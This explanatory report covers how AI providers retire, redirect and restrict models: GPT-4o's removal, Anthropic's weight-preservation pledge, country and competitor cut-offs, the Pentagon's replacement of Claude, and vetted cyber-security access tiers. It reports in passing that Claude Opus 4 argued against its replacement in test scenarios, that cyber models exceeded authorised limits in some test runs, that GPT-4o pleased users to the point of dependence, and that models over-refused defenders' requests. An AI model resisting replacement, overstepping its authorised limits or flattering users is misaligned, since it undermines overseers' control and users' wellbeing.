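OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update in a day because almost nobody relied on it yet. Most withdrawals come later, when a provider retires a version that customers have used for a year or more. Providers also cut off particular customers, or everyone in a country, while still serving others.

### How much notice customers get

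| Provider | Stated minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for most models, three for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months, ending 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending 22 January 2027 |
| Google (Gemini API) | "Advance notice", with no fixed length | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days, ending 9 March 2026 |

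OpenAI's stated minimum notice for retiring ordinary models is six months, but it allows itself to move faster for safety or legal compliance. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API, and its announcement cited neither reason. A developer started a thread on OpenAI's forum about the shutdown coming "without required notice".

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists a date before which each current model will not be retired, usually a year after its release, so customers know from the start roughly how long they can count on it. The notice customers get before a retirement has become shorter, from about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 to about two months for every retirement Anthropic has announced since April 2026.

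The dates in Google's *Gemini deprecations* are the earliest on which a model could be retired. Google often redirects requests to a newer model instead of refusing them, sometimes without warning. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it announced that requests for that model were already going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, Google limited the older Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and told them it was not retiring the models. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced six weeks later that it was retiring two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and began redirecting their requests on 1 December.

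Google sometimes keeps models available longer than planned. It postponed the retirement of one image model from October 2026 to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

A model's end date can also depend on who sells it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, stops accepting new customers for a model 12 months after launch and sets its retirement date at 18 months. It may retire a model earlier if it finds a security or compliance problem. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the versions of Claude they operate. When one seller retires a model, a customer may therefore gain some months by moving to another seller, and the model's behaviour should change much less than if the customer switched models.

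### Why providers retire models

Providers retire models mainly to free computing capacity. For a model to answer promptly, its provider has to keep the weights loaded on expensive chips, even if few people use the model. Those chips could be serving a newer model. Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones, and Google gave a similar reason for limiting access to Gemini 2.5.

Old models also take up employees' time. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists customer support, testing and safety monitoring among the work each extra model requires. When somebody discovers a new jailbreak, the provider has to test it on every model it still offers. Older models may also lack safety training that later ones received.

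Some customers can pay to keep using a model after its public shutdown. OpenAI may rent them dedicated computers to run it on.

### What breaks when a version goes

Software that requests a retired Claude model gets an error. The error is easy to notice, and a developer can often fix it by changing the model's name in the code. It is harder to check that the new model does the same work as the old one.

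When a provider redirects requests from a retired model to a newer one, customers avoid an error but may not notice the change. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the newer model's price. The newer model also rejects some of the old settings, including those that control how much answers vary between attempts. Google plans a similar switch for Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December 2026, nine weeks after its release. Its replacement accepts the same requests but may reason for longer, which can raise the bill or make a customer's software time out.

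Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured such changes in 2023 by giving the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the second drop occurred because the June version put extra formatting marks around its code. AI Snake Oil pointed out that this change in behaviour did not show that the model had become worse at programming. Software that ran the answers automatically would still have failed.

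A model can score better on tests and still fail in this way. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who wrote that "it's impossible to prevent regression on 100% use cases/prompts", especially if developers have adapted their prompts to an older model's quirks. Some uses depend on those quirks. On OpenAI's forum, one developer feared that retiring an image model would change the look of a game, and another asked the company to keep two speech models because users knew their voices.

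Customers may also have to switch models repeatedly. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model that tracked the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as a replacement. It shut down that replacement on 23 July. The hypothetical hospital company would have had to test its letters with one replacement and then, within months, with another.

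### GPT-4o is removed and restored

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) observed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. When users reopened old GPT-4o conversations, the conversations continued with GPT-5.

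OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to choose a model for users so that they would not face a confusing menu. Many users objected, and by the next day Sam Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI had never stopped offering GPT-4o through the API, so it did not have to put the model back into service.

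*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts on X from the nine days around GPT-4o's removal. About 13% described depending on the model for work or similar tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Others said they had lost a friend, and some had given the model a name.

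Lai also found that posts mentioning the loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (28% against 15%). Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%, though there were only 31 of these. Such posts were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. This suggests that the sudden removal caused some of the anger, and that OpenAI might have avoided part of it by letting people keep GPT-4o for a while. The study cannot show how ordinary users felt, because all the posts came from 381 accounts using the protest's hashtag, #keep4o.

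People also grew attached to models other than ChatGPT's. Less than two weeks before GPT-5's launch, people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

The protest also became an argument for retiring GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. On this view, a provider that always gives way to protest will find it hardest to withdraw the models that people depend on in unhealthy ways. But people also protest when they lose a tool they need for work, so a protest alone is weak evidence that a model is harmful.

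Many of the protesters also called the newer models cold or robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models and concluded that empathy was not the difference. Even if two models score equally on a clinical measure of empathy, someone who has talked to one of them every day for a year may still notice that the other sounds different.

### The final retirement

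Even before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users who chose the model did not always get it. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. The users most attached to GPT-4o could therefore lose access to it during the conversations they particularly wanted it for.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and liked its warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of newer models and let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions, but the announcement did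 not mention them.

The 0.1% figure makes demand look smaller than it was. OpenAI did not say whether the figure included free users, who had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August 2025. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that month, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use two dated versions, from August and November 2024, through the API until 14 January 2027. OpenAI never published a dated copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew, so access to that version ended when OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

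Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Posting was heaviest around the final retirement of GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not reverse. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as other models or access through the API. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent.

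The protest in February was louder than the one in August but achieved less, probably in part because far fewer people were still using GPT-4o. OpenAI had also given some warning this time and had spent six months adapting its newer models in response to the complaints. The two episodes differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most, but restoring the model in August appears to have made it easier to remove later.

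### Anthropic's promises about retired models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make old models publicly available again. Until then, a retired model can be recovered, as Codex was in 2023, but only if Anthropic decides to bring it back.

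Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers need old models for comparison. Retirement also raised a safety concern, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 had argued against being replaced and had sometimes behaved badly when it had no acceptable way to prevent it. If models learn that retirement is final, they may have more reason to resist it. Finally, Anthropic considered it possible that models have interests that retirement could harm.

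For that last reason, Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed about future models, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral but included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published guidance for those users. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept the model available to paying users of its chat product and, on request, through the API.

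Anthropic does not make this exception for every model. Hong reported in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Anthropic planned to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the menu in its chat product on 15 May 2026. Anthropic retired it from the API on 30 November. At both companies, consumers lost a popular model months before businesses did, even though consumers are less able to switch to an API.

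Preserving weights privately does not satisfy users who want a model that nobody can take away. Before OpenAI shut down its video model Sora 2, one person on OpenAI's forum asked the company to publish the weights.

### Blocking a country and checking identities

In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers in China to say it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July, about two weeks later. OpenAI had never officially offered its API in China, but many developers there had reached it through servers abroad. The company gave no reason beyond its list of supported countries.

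Within days, OpenAI's Chinese competitors Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Zhipu offered free use of their own models and help with switching. Some developers could still legally use OpenAI's models despite the block, because Microsoft continued to sell them to eligible business customers in China from data centres outside the country.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted API access to its most advanced models. Someone at the organisation had to present a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the checks because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules.

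The checks mostly affected new models, so few existing products stopped working. Developers who could not or would not pass could stay with older models, and some complained about handing over identity documents. Businesses that bought the models through Microsoft went through its approval process instead. Such a check is easier to impose before a model has many users than after a product depends on it. However, developers who stay with older models to avoid the check will have to move when those models retire.

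### Cutting off competitors

Windsurf, a company that makes an AI coding tool, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan later said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers.

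Windsurf bought some access from other companies that ran Claude, but not enough to serve everyone. It stopped offering the affected models to free users, let customers use a newer model through their own Anthropic accounts, and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. Windsurf also complained publicly, but Anthropic did not change its position. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf then fell through. In July another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, which removed the main reason for the cut-off, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

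Anthropic then cut off OpenAI itself, Wired reported on 1 August 2025. OpenAI's staff had been using Claude for programming shortly before the launch of GPT-5, which came out a week after the report, and Anthropic's terms forbade customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic agreed to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests, so OpenAI did not need an intermediary for those.

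On 5 September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that were more than 50% owned by businesses based in unsupported countries, including China, wherever those companies operated. The rule took effect immediately. Anthropic argued that governments could force such companies to share data or help intelligence agencies, and that the companies could use Claude to develop competing models. It had already refused customers located in China, but some Chinese businesses had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries.

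Enforcement took time. Trae, a coding tool owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered Claude until November and then continued with other models. Other users hid who they were. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that they could use to train their own models. Some of the developers had bought access from resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Anthropic could close the accounts once it discovered them, but it could not recover the answers already collected.

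### One customer or many

A provider can cut off one customer faster than it can retire a model that many people like. Anthropic removed most of Windsurf's access in under a week, while OpenAI needed two attempts over six months to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The technical step is similar, and the difference is mainly in who can push back. Windsurf could complain but could not threaten Anthropic with the loss of many other subscribers. Neither could OpenAI, which was already a competitor when Anthropic cut off its access.

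This does not make cut-offs more effective than retirements. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, nobody could get it back there by opening another account. A customer who has been cut off may still reach the same model through a cloud company, a subsidiary or a false account, because it is still running for everyone else. The more other customers a provider wants to keep, the more of these routes it has to monitor.

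## February to October 2026: the Pentagon removes Claude, and what switching costs

In 2026 the US Department of Defense stopped using Anthropic's Claude, which had become part of its intelligence work. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf and OpenAI, but this time the customer ended access. Anthropic wanted to keep the contract and repeatedly offered to help with the removal if the Pentagon decided to leave, so the case is weak evidence about whether a provider would withdraw a profitable model. It is much better evidence about how hard it is to switch models, because it shows how long a powerful customer took to replace one after its own leaders ordered it to.

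### The dispute and the order

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all limits on the military's lawful use of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet control such weapons reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI made possible. The Pentagon refused to give a supplier what it saw as a veto over military decisions.

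On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies from hostile countries. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military units and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

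On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company was not a supply-chain risk under one of the two laws the Pentagon had used. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's ban under the other law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law's definition of a supply-chain risk does not require a bad motive.

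Anthropic could not have ended the Pentagon's access by itself. It supplied Claude to the Pentagon or its contractors, who ran the model inside government networks. Once the model was in place, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The usage restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In this respect the Pentagon was closer to a company that holds the weights than to an ordinary API customer. If Anthropic had found a dangerous fault in the model, it would have had to ask the people running it to switch it off.

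### How Claude became hard to remove

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reported in March 2026 that until recently no other AI system could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Even a better and cheaper model from a competitor first had to pass the military's security reviews.

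The military used Claude most heavily through the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the data-analysis company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, the data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Maven had tens of thousands of users by 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to $1.3 billion, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

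Many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A Reuters article in Air Force Times reported that Palantir would have to find another model and rebuild parts of its software. Going back to older tools would also have been difficult. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military once used to analyse data, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

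The Pentagon kept expanding Maven while it removed Claude. In a letter dated 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the platform a permanent programme with stable funding, although it still relied on Claude. A platform can outlast any model inside it, but Palantir had to replace Claude while more and more people were using the system.

Staff had also adapted to Claude, learning by trial and error which prompts worked badly and which answers to check. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the change was likely to affect the most skilled users most, because they had built the most customised workflows. Some developers stood to lose agents they had built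 to search large amounts of data. One official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Excel.

Some users delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them return quickly.

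Delay made sense for each of these users, because switching early would have been wasted effort if the dispute ended, and a settlement was a realistic possibility. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close". In April, Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up".

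### Seven months, against several estimates

People involved in the change gave very different estimates, partly because they were timing different tasks.

| Task | Estimated or actual time |
|---|---|
| Installing another model on a classified network | Minutes, according to Scientific American |
| Starting to move military operations in Iran off Claude | More than a month, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in March |
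| Removing Anthropic's products from the whole department | Six months, as ordered |
| Certifying a new system to replace an existing one | 12 to 18 months, according to a contractor's chief executive |
| Ending all use of Claude | 220 days from Trump's order to the Pentagon's confirmation |

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave the second estimate, which appears in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, gave the longest estimate. He had helped the military introduce chatbots and expected it to lose productivity as well as money.

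Davies' memo let units keep Claude beyond the deadline for critical national security work if they had no workable alternative and submitted a plan for limiting the risks. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), expected many requests for this exception. Contractors had to certify that they had removed Anthropic's products, and Turner thought they might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from the company.

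Signing new suppliers took less time than getting their models into use. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the February order. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to launch ChatGPT in early July on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. It launched there on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

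On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, more than a month after its deadline, the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It did not explain the delay.

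Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude a week before the announcement, including for intelligence and operations against Iran. Some of this use could have been part of the remaining 10%, or outside Maven, but the sources described Claude as still widely used, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Michael had reason to present the move as nearly complete, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and may each have seen only part of the department. The date Claude left Maven is therefore uncertain, but the date by which the whole department had stopped using it is firmer.

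The war also makes the case harder to interpret. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, so the Pentagon had to replace Claude during the operations for which it most needed a model. In peacetime it might have moved faster, or felt less urgency about approving alternatives. Saunders' estimate still looks too pessimistic for the department as a whole, though some systems may have been harder to certify than others.

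Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much sooner. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its version, then asked staff to identify what depended on it and find alternatives. So a customer can end access to a model within days if it accepts some disruption. The Pentagon tried to find a replacement before giving up Claude, which took most of the seven months. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide in June 2026, the month Anthropic launched it.

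### Why early choices persist

Economists have debated since the 1980s whether such dependence leads people to keep inferior technology. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David used typewriter keyboards as an example of path dependence. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY dominant even after the faster Dvorak layout appeared in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

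W. Brian Arthur turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive in random order and each makes one permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In a simplified version of the model, someone who prefers B will still choose A if:

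**r × (nA − nB) > d**

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, r is the value each earlier adopter adds, and d is the strength of the person's preference for B. Suppose each adopter adds one point of value and the preference for B is worth 20 points. Once A is ahead by 21 adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, and B can never catch up. The chance order of early adopters can therefore decide the winner, even if B would have served everyone better with the same number of users.

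Claude's position at the Pentagon partly fits this model. Each new workflow and trained user made Claude more useful to the next unit. But Claude's early lead came from a long security review rather than luck. Adopters in Arthur's model also never switch, so the model explains why newcomers choose the leading technology but not what existing users lose by leaving it.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged David's history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments poorly controlled and pointed to a 1956 government study with much worse results for Dvorak. In that study, typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they argued that keeping an old technology is not necessarily a mistake, because the alternative may be no better, or too little better to justify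 switching. They considered path dependence a failure only if people could have known about a better option and switched to it at an acceptable cost.

Their objection applies to Claude as well. Many of the staff and contractors who spoke to Reuters in March thought Claude was better than its rivals. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. If he was right, those users had little reason to miss Claude by then. But his account does not show that staff were wrong in March, because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and the other models had had six months to improve.

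People may also confuse a model with the tools around it. One US official told Vincent that a person could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government computers. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, which had no API and did not let users build agents.

Michael did admit one mistake, the Pentagon's reliance on a single model. This is closer to the avoidable failure that Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind. Having a second approved model before the dispute would have required money and staff time, but the Pentagon could have foreseen that one supplier might fall behind, fail or refuse its terms.

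Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) describes how suppliers may offer new customers a bargain and charge them more once leaving has become expensive. At the Pentagon, the work of leaving Claude included getting new security approvals, rewriting prompts and retraining staff.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic less power over it than this theory might suggest. The Pentagon could threaten to exclude Anthropic from other government business, and had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Most customers can't put comparable pressure on a provider.

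### When withdrawal is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows how dependence affects the decision to withdraw a dangerous model. Withdrawal is worthwhile only if the expected harm it avoids exceeds the customers' switching costs plus the provider's own loss:

**p × D × e > N × s + L**

On the left, p is the probability that the model will cause a serious incident if it stays available, D is the damage such an incident would do, and e is the share of that expected damage that withdrawal would prevent. On the right, N is the number of dependent customers, s is their average switching cost, and L is what the provider loses.

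Suppose, using invented numbers, that an incident costing $10 billion has a 1% chance of happening. Withdrawing the model would prevent only half the expected damage, because some criminals would find another model. The expected harm avoided is 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.5, or $50 million. Replacing the model costs each customer $200,000, and the provider loses $50,000 for every customer it cuts off.

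| Invented example | 100 dependent customers | 10,000 dependent customers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $50 million | $50 million |
| Customers' switching costs | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Provider's loss | $5 million | $500 million |
| Total cost of withdrawal | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| Is withdrawal worthwhile? | Yes | No |
| Probability of an incident needed to justify withdrawal | More than 0.5% | More than 50% |

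The model is equally dangerous in both columns. With 100 customers, a small chance of a disastrous incident is enough to justify withdrawing it, but with 10,000, the provider would need to think such an incident more likely than not. The provider may not have evidence that strong until the harm has begun.

The example assumes that the danger stays the same as more customers adopt the model. That is plausible if the main threat is one skilled attacker, who needs only one account. But the danger could grow in proportion to the number of customers, for example if a fault caused each customer's software to make costly mistakes. With 10,000 customers, the expected harm avoided would then rise to $5 billion, and withdrawal would still be worthwhile.

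Withdrawal can also become worthwhile if switching costs less. In the example with 10,000 customers, the combined cost to the provider and each customer would have to fall from $250,000 to less than $5,000. Advance notice would reduce the cost, but the model would remain dangerous during the notice period. A provider could instead cut off only the riskiest customers and apply the same inequality to that smaller group.

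A provider deciding for itself may reach a different answer, because it does not bear all the losses in the inequality. It loses its own revenue, but most of the harm from an incident and most of the switching costs would fall on other people. The provider has to take more of its customers' costs into account if they can sue or leave for a competitor, and more of the harm if victims can sue.

### Quick swaps and several suppliers

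Some evidence suggests that switching models is often much easier than it was at the Pentagon. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, but getting the replacement approved and reconnecting the software around it was slow. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon took months. Much of the delay may therefore reflect the Pentagon's procedures more than AI itself, and a small company without classified data could avoid most of it.

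Defence start-ups reacted much faster than the department they supplied. Within about a week of the order, ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had reduced their use of Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They may not have finished, and they could keep Claude for other work, so their experience does not show that a company could replace it everywhere that quickly.

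Surveys suggest that companies usually have several models available but seldom change their main supplier. In its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures reported that 11% of the technical leaders it surveyed had switched AI vendors in the previous year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had done neither. Menlo surveyed only about 150 people and is a major investor in Anthropic.

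A low switching rate doesn't prove that switching costs are high, because a company satisfied with its provider has no reason to leave even if leaving would be easy. Upgrading also involves some of the same work as switching, such as new tests, but the two-thirds who upgraded could usually keep the same contract, security approval and interface.

Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 companies for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. It found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Companies used several models both to avoid depending on one supplier and because different models were good at different tasks. Some said that switching became harder once they had built agents, because changing the model could affect every later step of a long task.

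A company that uses one model for programming and another for customer service doesn't necessarily have a backup for either job. To create one, it must test the second model on the first model's work and update those tests as both models change. The Pentagon now has several approved suppliers, and Michael has said different models are better suited to different missions. If each mission builds its own workflows around its preferred model, losing one supplier will disrupt fewer people than losing Claude did, but those people may still need months to replace it.

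## February to November 2026: vetted tiers for models with hacking and biology skills

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, AI companies were deciding who could use the hacking skills of their newest models. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Security teams often have to write an exploit to learn whether a vulnerability is serious, so a filter that blocks exploits also blocks part of their work.

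The wording of a request rarely shows what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it. Trusted access programmes therefore check the user as well as the request.

### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals, and OpenAI invited a small number of organisations to use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added further tiers and gave users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained for security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, this model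 could analyse software without its source code, which helps specialists study malware. By then, OpenAI was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). It now had three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and the Cyber model. CyberMaterial reported that OpenAI improved the Cyber model in June but offered the new version to only about 30 partners.

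Many defenders were still complaining about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI introduced the Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers. Blue removed the filters on cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model, but kept the training that made the model refuse some of them. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

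OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. Blue approval made almost no difference for these requests. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. The test measured only whether a model would answer. In another test, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, partly because some of its reports were too short.

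OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, first to selected Red customers. It rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model helped OpenAI's researchers write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. When OpenAI left out its usual safety instructions, the model exceeded its authorised limits in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

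| Level of access | Who can apply | Main checks | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity or business verification; individuals need a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and a company-wide login system | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
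| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers | Approval for this model; by default, API requests must come from approved network addresses | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue customers can use OpenAI's newest general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but only with ordinary safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for these customers. Until then, those who want fewer refusals have to use an older model.

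### What OpenAI can take back

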